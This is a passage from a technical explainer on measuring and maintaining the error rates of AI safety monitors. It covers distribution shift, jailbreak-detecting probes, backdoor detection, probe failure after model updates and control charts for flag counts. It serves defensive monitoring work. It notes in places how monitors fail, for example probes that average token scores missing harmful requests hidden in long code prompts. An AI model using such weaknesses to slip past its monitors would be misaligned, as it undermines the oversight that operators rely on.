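w(x) = density of x in new traffic / density of x in old traffic.

The new FPR is the total weight of the harmless exchanges that the monitor flags, divided by the total weight of all harmless exchanges.

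Suppose the company has 20,000 labelled harmless exchanges, and the monitor flags ten of them. Only 200 of the exchanges are about chemistry, but they include four of the ten flags. If chemistry's share of traffic has grown from 1% to 4%, each chemistry exchange gets a weight of 4 and every other exchange 0.97. The ten flags now count as 4 × 4 + 6 × 0.97 = 21.8, which gives an FPR of 0.109%. With prevalence still at 0.01%, this would explain the doubled flag rate without any increase in harm.

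However, almost three-quarters of that estimate comes from four exchanges. The 95% confidence interval for four flags in 200 exchanges is about 0.5% to 5%, so even if everything else were exact, the new FPR could be between 0.05% and 0.23%.

The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², measures how much precision is lost to unequal weights. It is about 18,300 for the 20,000 exchanges but only 6.8 for the ten flags, which determine the precision of a rare-event estimate. *JAWS* (2022) compared reweighted prediction intervals with unweighted ones from a correspondingly smaller sample, and found that the smaller effective sample accounted for most or all of the extra variability from reweighting.

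Larger weights can make the estimate unreliable. Suppose one of the ten false flags came from a vet's question about sedatives, and a new customer has made such questions 50 times as common. That one exchange would contribute 50 / 20,000, or 0.25 percentage points, to the FPR, five times the entire original rate. If the old sample had not included it, the company would have seen no increase at all. Reweighting also cannot account for kinds of questions that never appeared in the old data, because there are no examples to reweight.

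Theoretical guarantees for reweighting require the average squared weight to be finite, and *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) warns that this condition often fails in practice. *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017) gives an example in which the variance of the weights grows exponentially as the old data cover a narrower part of the new population.

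The company would also have to estimate the weights, since exchanges don't come sorted into kinds. A common way is to train a classifier to tell old exchanges from new ones and convert its odds into weights. The more features the classifier uses, the better it can separate the two months and the more extreme the weights become. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) therefore recommends selecting features before weighting. But if the company drops a feature that affects both the traffic mix and the chance of a false flag, the weights no longer correct for changes in that feature.

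*Robust Importance Weighting for Covariate Shift* (2019) instead proposes fitting a model that predicts the outcome from the inputs, then using the weights only to correct that model's errors. If the predictions are good, the corrections are small and large weights do less harm. Zou and colleagues also extend their estimators of the TPR and FPR to covariate shift. The company must then decide whether the rate should describe the labelled traffic, the unlabelled traffic or both combined, and here it wants the rate for the new, unlabelled month.

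### Confidence and disagreement

If a classifier's scores are calibrated, the average score of the flagged exchanges equals the monitor's precision, so precision can be estimated without new labels. But a classifier calibrated on old traffic may not stay calibrated on new traffic. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, argue that such estimates tend to overstate performance after a shift, because classifiers are often confident when they misclassify unfamiliar cases.

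Their alternative compares the detector's outputs with the proportions of the true labels in its training data, and treats a larger gap as a sign of more errors. This suits cases where those proportions stay roughly constant. The company can't assume that when it is trying to find out whether harm has increased, since a real increase would also widen the gap.

Other researchers look for disagreement between models. Many different classifiers can fit the old data about equally well. If they agree on a new case, the old data are probably enough to determine the answer, but if they disagree, the deployed classifier's prediction may be unreliable. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) use this idea in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* to raise an alarm when a model has deteriorated.

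In one method, researchers train a neural network whose last layer is a probability distribution over classifiers, and use its average prediction as the deployed model. They then draw many batches of old inputs, sample a set of alternative predictions for each batch, and record the largest share of cases on which any one alternative differs from the deployed model. These records show how much disagreement is normal. In deployment, they do the same with a batch of new inputs and raise an alarm if the disagreement is higher than in, say, 90% of the old batches. This deployment step needs neither labels nor the original training data.

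Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on three datasets where models were known to deteriorate. The table compares how often it and two other methods raised an alarm. Detectron, an earlier disagreement method, retrains models during deployment. The test from Lipton and colleagues checks for a change in the classifier's outputs.

| Dataset | New method, 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases | Detectron, 50 cases | Lipton and colleagues, 50 cases |
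|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease at different hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% | 82% | 46% |
| Newly collected photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% | 83% | 12% |
| Tissue slides from different hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% | 96% | 87% |

The new method did about as well as Detectron on the slides and somewhat worse on the other two datasets at 50 cases. Its results were also noisy. On heart disease, the detection rate with 50 cases had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points over ten runs.

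The method's main advantage is that it is designed to ignore changes that don't harm the model's performance. In a test on hospital records, Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on patients from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days. The model's performance barely changed in later years, and the method raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and applied it to older ones, performance fell, and both this method and the others detected the problem.

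They also prove guarantees for an idealised version with two classes. The false-alarm rate is at most the chosen level plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training data grows. With enough new cases, the method is nearly certain to detect a real deterioration, but only if the worst disagreement is larger on new inputs than on old ones. Otherwise, the chance of detecting it stays about as low as the false-alarm rate, however many cases arrive.

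The guarantees assume that the rule for labelling cases has not changed. If a company rewrites its policy, classifiers trained on the old labels can agree perfectly and still all be wrong. Zang and colleagues add that models trained on the same data may make the same mistakes, as a monitor and an AI judge can.

Rare errors are also hard to detect. If the doubling of the flag rate comes entirely from new false flags, they make up 0.058% of traffic, so 97% of random batches of 50 exchanges would contain none. The company would need much larger batches or would have to compare only flagged exchanges. Even then, it would get a warning of deterioration, not an estimate of the FPR.

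### Two explanations for the doubled flag rate

The company's 11,600 flags have two simple explanations. Either prevalence rose about eightfold and the monitor works as before, or prevalence stayed the same and the FPR more than doubled.

| | Prevalence rose | FPR rose |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.083% | 0.01% |
| FPR | 0.05% | 0.108% |
| Correct flags | 6,600 | 800 |
| False flags | 5,000 | 10,800 |
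| Missed harmful exchanges | 1,650 | 200 |
| Precision | 57% | 7% |

If harm rose, the company should look for an attack and might lower its threshold to catch more harm, but if the FPR rose, lowering the threshold would block even more innocent users. The flag count would also fit a mix of the two or a change in the TPR.

Unlabelled traffic can sometimes rule out an assumption. If only prevalence had changed (pure label shift), the new traffic would consist of the old harmful and harmless exchanges in slightly different proportions. An eightfold rise in harmful exchanges increases their share of traffic by only 0.07 percentage points, so it can't raise chemistry's share from 1% to 4%. But ruling out pure label shift doesn't establish that the new chemistry questions are harmless, because they might come from students or from people who want to build weapons.

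Han and colleagues prove a general version of this point. If the relation between inputs and labels can change freely, even complete knowledge of the old labelled distribution and unlimited unlabelled inputs from the new one are not enough to determine how the classifier's scores are distributed within each true class. The FPR depends on the score distribution within the harmless class.

The proof constructs two versions of the new traffic with identical inputs but different labels. In the running example, the 5,800 extra flagged texts could be harmful in one version and harmless in the other. The texts, scores and flags are the same in both, so any method that uses only those must give the same answer for both and be wrong about at least one, no matter how much unlabelled traffic is available.

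Under a clear policy, the text of an exchange usually determines its label, but somebody still has to read the text and apply the policy. Old labels can't replace this step for a kind of exchange that reviewers have never seen.

Label-free methods can still work if the new traffic differs from the old only in the way the method assumes, such as label shift or covariate shift. In experiments with real shifts, Han and colleagues used old labels to set a separate threshold for each class, aiming to include the correct label 90% of the time. On corrupted photographs, the rate for the worst class was 67%, up from 39% with a single shared threshold. When they moved a system that recognises human actions to a different dataset, the rate for the worst class stayed near zero, and they could not have told from the old thresholds which outcome to expect.

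Whatever the shift, the flag rate is still an upper bound on the FPR, apart from the small correction for prevalence, so the new FPR is at most about 0.116%. The company would not need new labels if its target were 0.2%, but it does need them with a target of 0.1%.

### The cost of new labels

Han and colleagues also calculate how many new labels are enough to set reliable thresholds. For each class, the minimum is

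m = ln(δ / 2K) / ln(1 − α),

where K is the number of classes, α is the error rate the operator will tolerate in that class, and δ is the chance of failure it will accept overall. With two classes and a 5% chance of failure, the company would need about 4,400 labelled harmless exchanges to set a threshold with an FPR below 0.1%. This is more than the 3,000 of the rule of three because the procedure requires greater confidence for each class. For a TPR of at least 80%, it would need 20 labelled harmful exchanges.

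The 20 take much more work to find than the 4,400, because at a prevalence of 0.01% reviewers would have to read about 200,000 random exchanges to get them. Han and colleagues saw the same problem in a simulation with 345 classes, where the most common class was ten times as common as the rarest. They drew as many labels as a perfectly balanced sample would have needed, but an average of 59% of the classes still lacked a usable threshold.

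A small set of new labels can also show where a classifier has become unreliable. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) leaves the old classifier unchanged and trains a second model to predict when the classifier is wrong. This can take less data than retraining the classifier. In the simplest case, where random label errors make the classifier equally unreliable everywhere, the second model only has to learn a single error rate.

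Reviewing a few dozen randomly chosen flags would be enough to distinguish a precision of 57% from one of 7%, so the company can choose between its two explanations without setting new thresholds or training another model.

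## How error rates move when the traffic or the model changes

One explanation for the company's doubled flag rate was that its FPR had risen from 0.05% to 0.108%. A small change in the traffic could cause this. If the scores of harmless exchanges follow a normal distribution, raising their average by a little over a fifth of a standard deviation would be enough. Nearly all harmless exchanges would still score far below the threshold, but the FPR depends only on the few that score above it, and a small shift in the average can double their number.

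### Why the tail is fragile

Suppose a monitor flags 1% of harmless cases, and the scores of those cases are normally distributed. The threshold then lies 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average. If the average rises by half a standard deviation, the gap shrinks to 1.83 and the false-positive rate rises to 3.4%. If instead the standard deviation grows by 30%, the gap is 2.33 / 1.3 = 1.79 new standard deviations and the false-positive rate is 3.7%. If both happen, the gap is 1.83 / 1.3 = 1.40 and the false-positive rate is 8.0%.

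The effect is larger for stricter thresholds:

| Original FPR | Average up by half a standard deviation | Spread 30% wider | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.6% | 10.3% | 18.9% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 3.7% | 8.0% |
| 0.05% | 0.26% | 0.57% | 1.6% |

The two changes together multiply an FPR of 5% by about four and an FPR of 0.05% by about 32. Real scores are rarely exactly normal, and a heavier tail makes the FPR less sensitive to such changes. With an exponential distribution, a rise in scores of half a standard deviation multiplies the FPR by only 1.65, however strict the threshold.

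Such a change can leave the AUROC unaffected, because the cases keep their order if every score rises by the same amount. If harmful scores in the running example are also normal, with the same spread as harmless ones, a TPR of 80% at an FPR of 0.05% implies an AUROC of 0.998. After all scores rise by half a standard deviation, the AUROC is still 0.998, but the monitor flags 26,300 harmless exchanges instead of 5,000. It also catches 910 harmful ones instead of 800, and precision falls from 14% to about 3%. If only the harmless scores had risen, the AUROC would have fallen only to 0.995.

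A threshold can also miss its target FPR by chance, even when the traffic has not changed. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) reports 20 attempts to set a threshold for a 5% FPR, each on a different random split of the same data into 200 and 800 cases. The FPR on the held-out cases averaged 4.84% but ranged from 2.38% to 8.62%.

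### From curated prompts to real users

Developers often set thresholds on tidy public data because they have no labelled traffic yet. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested how well such thresholds keep their false-positive rate on prompts from real users. They ran five detectors on each of four open chat models. Four of the detectors look for jailbreaks in the model's internal activity, and the fifth measures how unusual the text is. For each of the 20 combinations, they set the threshold to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then counted flags on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts.

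One of the detectors, MTK, compares a prompt's internal representation with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half harmless and half malicious. With Meta's Llama-2 model, its false-positive rate stayed close to 5% on other Dolly prompts. On ToxicChat prompts, the rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model.

Tehabsim and colleagues set each threshold using only 200 prompts, so about ten scored above it. They calculated that chance alone could plausibly raise the FPR to about 9%. Most of the 20 combinations exceeded that level, even after a correction for multiple comparisons. When they set MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat prompts, the FPR was lower than with Dolly, so the small sample doesn't explain the gap. On real conversations from WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations had an FPR above 5%, although the researchers relied on automatic labels to identify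 the harmless prompts.

MTK's reference set includes 300 harmless prompts from Dolly. Other Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' prompts, which made the threshold too low for real users' prompts and helps explain why MTK did badly. GradSafe, a detector that compares a prompt's gradients with those of known safe and unsafe prompts, does not use Dolly as a reference, but its FPR on ToxicChat still reached 26.0% on one model and 30.4% on another.

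Setting the thresholds on ToxicChat prompts instead of Dolly prompts cut MTK's FPR to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but the detectors also caught fewer attacks. A linear probe on Llama-2 caught 95% of jailbreaks with the Dolly threshold and 71% with the ToxicChat threshold, averaged over 12 types of attack. On Vicuna, the average fell from 77% to 40%. The Dolly thresholds that gave the higher catch rates also flagged 16% to 20% of the harmless ToxicChat prompts.

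A small change in the threshold can greatly change the share of attacks a monitor catches. One type of attack adds a specially chosen string to a harmful request. MTK on Llama-2 ranked these attacks well above harmless prompts, with an AUROC of 0.942, but caught only 11% of them at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, compared with all of them at 7.6%.

*SpecGuard* (2026) shows how the score of a harmless input can depend on the task. The system looks for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the input. It measures how often a model accepts the next tokens that a draft model proposes, and flags inputs with a low acceptance rate. Acceptance is high in maths and coding tasks because the next token is often predictable. A summary can continue in many reasonable ways, so harmless summaries have lower and more variable acceptance rates. A threshold set on code can therefore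 flag too many harmless summaries, even though the detector still separates them from triggered ones with an AUROC of 0.874.

### Old mail and new mail

Phishing detectors have the same difficulty, since privacy rules make it hard for organizations such as hospitals to collect labelled samples of their own legitimate email. In *CyberCane*, Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on public collections of phishing and legitimate mail, with the legitimate mail dating from 2002. They set each threshold to flag 1% of legitimate mail, then applied the detectors to a collection from 2025. The FPR of the detectors trained on both kinds of mail rose to between 20.2% and 22.9%. At that rate, a hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day would get about 2,000 false alarms a day instead of 100.

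Hakim and colleagues set the threshold using about 400 legitimate emails, so chance might explain an FPR of 2.5%, but not 20%. Even when they set it above the score of every legitimate email in the calibration set, the best of these detectors flagged 8.9% of legitimate mail from 2025. Yet the detectors could still tell the two kinds of new mail apart, and one had an AUROC of 0.989.

FPRs depended heavily on which legitimate mail was used for calibration. When two trained detectors were calibrated on a broad 2008 collection, their FPRs on 2025 mail were 8.8% and 10.6%. When they were calibrated on a single academic mailing list, the FPRs were 71.7% and 93.6%. Calibrating on the 2025 collection and testing on the older ones kept average FPRs below 1%, probably because these detectors give some legitimate 2025 mail high scores, which raises the threshold to a level that older mail rarely reaches.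 Calibrating on varied or difficult mail therefore seems safer than calibrating on a narrow sample, though the detectors will miss more phishing if the real traffic is easy to classify.

This was a severe test because the mail spans more than 20 years and language models rewrote three-quarters of the emails in the 2025 collection. A real inbox might produce fewer false alarms.

Hakim and colleagues propose a detector that scores an email using its similarity to known phishing and some fixed rules, so legitimate mail affects only the threshold. In the main test, its false-positive rate was 5.4%, about a quarter of the other detectors' but more than five times the target. It caught 86% of phishing, while the detectors trained on both kinds of mail caught at least 98%. When the threshold was set using mail from the academic mailing list, its false-positive rate was 26.9%.

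### Long inputs

A change in prompt length alone can shift a monitor's error rates. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team trained most of the probes on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much, and also used short prompts to choose the thresholds. To test the probes on long prompts, they surrounded a request with code from public repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

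A probe scores each token, then combines these scores into one score for the prompt. The method of combining them largely determined how the probe failed.

| How the probe combines tokens | FPR, short prompts | FPR, long prompts | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Weighted average | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
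| Highest single tokens | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Highest ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Weighted average, trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |

One harmful request barely affects an average over a million tokens of code, so the averaging probe missed nearly every long attack. But its false-positive rate was lower on long prompts than on short ones, so an operator who looked only at false positives would have thought the probe had improved.

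Probes that use the highest score in a prompt are prone to false positives on long prompts, because a long prompt has more chances to produce a stray high score. A long session raises a monitor's chance of a false flag in the same way. The size of the effect depends on the probe's design. One probe had a false-positive rate of 82.1% on long prompts, while another, which used the highest-scoring single tokens, had a rate of 7.8%.

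Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that computes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and uses the highest average as its score. This lets one harmful passage trigger the probe but usually keeps a single odd token from doing so. On long prompts, it did nearly as well as a probe trained on long prompts, and the findings informed the probes Google DeepMind has deployed.

### Sepsis alerts in 2020

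The COVID-19 pandemic changed the traffic of the Epic Sepsis Model, a monitor already in use at many hospitals. The model warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a dangerous response to infection. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted its alerts before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case, using the same threshold throughout and counting at most one alert per patient per day.

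Three weeks before the first case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and the model produced 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day. Patients fell by 35% and alerts rose by 43%, so the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Two weeks later, there were 1,504 alerts a day. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

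Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left them with sicker patients on average. That can explain only part of the rise. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 daily alerts would have been 14% of the 6,634 patients. The other 410 daily alerts must have come from patients who were new or had become sicker, or from higher scores for the same kind of patient.

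The nurses had 43% more alerts to deal with, but the alert count can't show whether the FPR rose, and Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because many COVID-19 patients were dangerously ill. Others may have been correct but of little use, because hospitals designed many of their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections.

### A new model under an old probe

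A probe can also go wrong when the traffic stays the same. When the company updates the model that the probe reads, the same prompt produces different activations and a different score.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, left most probes intact. Fine-tuning (further training) often made them worse at ranking harmful cases above harmless ones. The model usually still contained the information the probes needed, but the probes were no longer reading it in the right direction.

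After a model update, a probe can still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones but have the wrong false-positive rate. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) measures how often this happens in 16 updates to publicly available models. For each update, Shire and Kim trained a linear probe on the old model to recognise harmful prompts and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then ran the same prompts through the new model without changing the probe or threshold. They tested two of the updates on a second dataset, for a total of 18 cases.

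In ten of the 18 cases the FPR at least doubled, and in one it fell by more than half. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when Mistral-7B went from its base version to one trained to follow instructions. The AUROC fell by 0.0058, from 0.9170 to 0.9112, which was the largest change in any of the 18 cases. The TPR roughly doubled, from 40% to 79%, because the scores of harmful prompts rose as well.

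A later update to the instruction-following version of Mistral-7B had the opposite effect, cutting the probe's FPR to about a twentieth of its old value and its TPR from 74% to 37%. The AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. Users would have noticed fewer false flags, but the operator might not have noticed that the probe was missing many more harmful prompts.

It is less clear how common such failures are in practice. Eight of the ten rises were among the first nine cases, most of which went from a base model to an instruction-following one. A company with a monitor already in service is more likely to replace one instruction-following model with another. In the nine cases closer to that situation, the FPR doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. Shire and Kim also formatted the prompts differently for the two groups, so the type of update may not fully explain the difference. All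 the models were open and had at most nine billion parameters.

The target rate also affected how much the FPR rose, as expected from the normal distribution. When thresholds were set for an FPR of 5% instead of 1%, the rate at least doubled in five cases instead of ten. The Mistral-7B update with the largest rise multiplied the FPR by about five at the 5% target, compared with about 15 at the 1% target.

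Shire and Kim also fine-tuned a Mistral model themselves, on either general instructions or safety data. After 25 training steps on safety data, the FPR at the worst-affected layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times for general instructions. More training did not raise the FPR further. They suggest that safety training shifts the activations of harmless prompts towards those the probe classifies as harmful, but call this an interpretation. Each result comes from a single training run.

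A small rise in the overall false-positive rate can hide a much larger rise on particular kinds of prompts. When Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini replaced Phi-3-mini, the overall rate rose by only 17%, but the probe flagged more than twice as many of the harmless XSTest prompts that sound dangerous.

### The mean and spread of harmless scores

Shire and Kim explain most of these changes with two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation of harmless scores. Call them μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it. Their two-moment model turns each old score x into

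μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁ / σ₀

and counts how many of the results reach the threshold. Suppose the old scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the threshold is 2.33, and the new scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.3. A prompt that used to score 1.5 now scores 0.5 + 1.5 × 1.3 = 2.45, so the probe flags it. Every prompt that used to score above about 1.4 is now over the threshold. With normal scores that is 8% of them, as in the earlier example, but the model uses the actual old scores and so does not need them to be normal.

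For the second group of nine updates, Shire and Kim recorded their predictions before they had any results. They applied the model to seven layers of each update and compared the predicted ratio of new to old FPR with the actual ratio. The two were within a factor of 1.5 of each other in 90.5% of the 63 comparisons, compared with 73.0% for a version that used only the change in the mean. Many of the FPRs had hardly moved, which made them easy to match. Among the 22 that had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the full model matched 77% and the simpler version 41%. The model can only be used to explain a change after it happens, because it needs the new scores of the same prompts whose FPR it estimates.

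A company could use the same two numbers, the mean and standard deviation, to check an update before release. It would recalculate them by running the harmless prompts that set the old threshold through the new model. It would then estimate the FPR before and after the update from a normal distribution, and raise an alarm if the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the example above, the ratio of 8% to 1% would raise the alarm.

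When only the model changes, the company can recheck the monitor on its old prompts without relabeling them, because a harmless prompt remains harmless whichever model receives it. If the monitor also scores replies, somebody has to label the new model's replies.

Shire and Kim compared this check with three others in 156 cases from the first group of updates, covering many layers of each model. The first raises an alarm if the AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends up below 0.70, a rule based on criteria from *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*. The second counts how many of the stored prompts reach the threshold before and after the update. The third is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for any difference between the old and new score distributions.

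| Check | Alarms when the FPR had doubled or halved | No alarm when it had not |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimate from mean and spread | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC rule missed almost all the failures because AUROC doesn't measure error rates at a particular threshold. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test caught nearly every failure but gave a false alarm in almost half of the harmless cases, since scores can shift without much effect in the tail. The simple count did about as well as the estimate from the mean and spread, so a company could use whichever is easier. The exact percentages are uncertain, because the 156 cases come from only seven updates and layers of the same model tend to behave alike.

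### Re-setting the threshold

If an update has moved the FPR, the company can choose a new threshold from the same stored prompts:

1. Run the stored harmless prompts through the new model and score them with the old probe.
2. Sort the scores.
3. Put the threshold where 1% of the prompts score at or above it.

Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 prompts for each case in the first group. Averaged over many random splits of the data, the FPR returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target in all nine cases. But a company would reset its threshold only once. With 1,000 prompts, ten scores determine the threshold, so the true FPR after a single reset could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. The method also depends on a reference set that nobody has tampered with.

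Setting a new threshold restores the FPR but not necessarily the TPR. After the Mistral-7B update that raised the FPR to 15.12%, the probe caught 79% of harmful prompts. With the new threshold it caught 35%, slightly less than the 40% before the update. A company that finds 35% too low has to retrain the probe.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* recommends another repair, which converts the new model's activations back into the form the probe was trained on. When Shire and Kim tried this, the AUROC was good, as it had been without the repair. But with one way of fitting the conversion, the FPR was still off by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case. With another, it was off by that much in between a third and two-thirds of cases, depending on the group of updates. An operator who repairs a probe this way still has to check the FPR at the threshold.

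Operators can also reset the threshold without the stored prompts, by choosing the value that keeps the flag rate on live traffic the same as before the update. Shire and Kim tested this with traffic in which 1% of prompts were harmful, and it worked well as long as that share did not change. When the share rose to 5% after the update, the extra harmful prompts took up most of the permitted flags, which raised the threshold. The FPR fell to less than a third of its target, and the TPR fell to between 20% and 32%.

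Many monitors have several thresholds, such as one to block a request and a lower one to record it for review. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, describes a way to recalibrate them all whenever a company retrains its monitor. The company scores a large set of harmless cases with the new version and calculates the FPR at every possible threshold. It then converts the scores to a fixed scale on which 0.5 always corresponds to an FPR of 0.1%, 0.7 to 0.01% and 0.85 to 0.001%, so customers can keep their existing settings. Cisco, where Berlin works, says that a customer who chose to block about one request in 1,000, for example, should not find a retrained model blocking one in 200.

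Berlin tested the method on credit card transactions, using about 60,000 legitimate ones to fit the scale and 139,000 others to check it. At the setting meant to give a 0.1% false-positive rate, the measured rate was 0.1005%. At the 0.01% setting, it was 0.0093%, but this estimate came from only 13 false flags and had a 95% confidence interval of 0.005% to 0.016%. Both sets came from a random split of the same data, so the test measures how accurate the method is when harmless traffic does not change.

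Berlin assumes that harmless traffic is fairly stable while attacks change quickly. That may be true of one customer from one month to the next, but it wasn't true when the phishing detectors were tested on a different collection of legitimate mail. A company that signs up a new kind of customer should expect the same problem. Resetting the threshold on old prompts would then give the right FPR only for the old traffic.

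The method also needs a large set of harmless cases. By Berlin's rule of thumb, which resembles the rule of 30, estimating an FPR of p to within a relative error r takes about 4 / (r²p) cases. Estimating the running example's FPR of 0.05% to within 25% would take 128,000 cases.

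## Detecting a change in the rate and finding its cause

A doubled flag rate is easy to notice, but a 5% rise is harder to distinguish from chance variation in flag counts. A company that investigates every unusual day will waste most of its effort. Once the company is confident that the rate has changed, it still has to work out whether a change in the monitor, the traffic or the amount of harm caused it.

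### Control charts

At a flag rate of 0.058%, a million exchanges should produce 580 flags. A service with a million exchanges a day could plot this count daily, but the company in the running example needs about three days to reach a million. If flags are independent, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, or about 24.

A control chart plots such counts over time, with limits three standard deviations above and below the average. Critical Manufacturing's *Number Of Defects (c)* gives the formula for factory defects, which puts the limits at 508 and 652 for an average of 580 flags. Limits of this width produce about 27 false alarms in 10,000 samples, according to teaching notes from Auburn University. A tip sheet from Ontario Tech University defines the average run length as 1/p, where p is the chance that a point falls outside the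 limits. That is about 370 points here, so a chart of daily counts would produce about one false alarm a year.

When traffic varies, the company can plot the flag rate instead, with limits of q ± 3√(q/n) for n exchanges. A quiet day with half a million exchanges would have limits of 0.048% and 0.068%.

These limits are too narrow if flags come in clusters. SPC for Excel's *Small Sample Case for c and u Control Charts* lists independence among the conditions for using these charts. Suppose that flags arrive in bursts of five and each burst comes from one user. A million exchanges then produce about 116 bursts, and the standard deviation of the flag count rises from 24 to 54. The correct limits are 418 and 742, and a company that kept the old ones would get a false alarm on about 18% of ordinary days. The size of the bursts isn't known in advance, so it is safer to calculate the standard deviation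 from past counts.

Those past counts should come from a fixed period. If the company compared each week with the previous four, a flag rate that rose by 1% a week might never cause an alarm, even though it would be 68% higher after a year.

### Adding up small deviations

A control chart judges each point separately, so it is slow to detect small changes that last. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up deviations from the expected count:

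S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − 580 − k),

where x_t is the latest count and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm sounds when the sum exceeds a limit h. According to SAS, which makes statistical software, one way to choose k and h is to aim for a long average run length when nothing has changed and a short one after a change.

To detect a rise of one standard deviation, from 580 flags to 604, the usual choice of k is half the rise, or 12 flags. Counts of 610, 600, 620 and 590 would then take the sum to 18, 26, 54 and 52, although none of them is close to the control limit of 652. With h at five standard deviations, or 120 flags, CUSUM raises a false alarm about once in 900 points. At three days a point, it detects the rise after about ten points (one month) on average, while the control chart takes about 40 (four months). The last point at which the sum was zero also gives a rough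 date for the change, which helps the company look for a cause.

A second sum with the signs reversed detects falls. If the monitor's TPR dropped from 80% to 40%, the expected count would fall only from 580 to 540, well inside the control limits. The second sum would still usually raise an alarm after about five points.

### The cost of repeated looks

Flag counts are easy to collect, but a company that also reviews cases every week may want to test whether its error rate has risen. If it runs 20 independent weekly tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The company could apply a Bonferroni correction, running each test at 0.25% to keep the total chance below 5%. But this makes each test less sensitive, and the company has to decide in advance how many tests it will run.

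In the glide tutorial's simulation, a chatbot's true rate of made-up facts stayed at 28% for 50 weeks, below the alarm threshold of 30%. An analyst who calculated a new confidence interval every week would have raised four false alarms.

Many companies use drift detectors, which compare new inputs with old ones and need no labels. In the ICLR workshop paper *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) tested five of them on census records with 14 features. Each simulated day, a detector compared a new batch of records with the reference data. For the first 30 days, the batches came from the same data, so every alarm was false. Singh then gradually raised the ages in the records by up to 20 years. The table gives averages over five runs.

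| Detector | False-alarm days in 30, batches of 50 | Batches of 100 | Batches of 200 | Drift days detected, 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index (PSI) | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 | 84% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 90% |
| Least-squares density difference | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 74% |
| Classifier that tells old from new | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 46% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0% |

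The population stability index (PSI) divides each feature into ten bins and measures how far the share of cases in each bin has moved, with a usual alarm threshold of 0.2. With 50 cases, each bin holds only about five, and chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly 0.18, so the threshold is almost useless for small batches, though reasonable for large ones. Maximum mean discrepancy had few false alarms but missed the drift completely.

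Singh also says that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the paper's results list identical counts with and without it. The uncorrected counts are also suspiciously low, because even a single test at the 5% level should give a false alarm on about 1.5 days in 30, and none of the three statistical tests averaged more than 0.6. The PSI results are more convincing because they match what one would calculate for small bins.

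### Anytime-valid monitoring

The company could not tell from a drift detector whether its error rate had risen, even if the detector never gave a false alarm. In *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, Cao (2026) applied a model of Californians' incomes in two other places, where the inputs differed from California's by similar amounts. The error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington, DC, but rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

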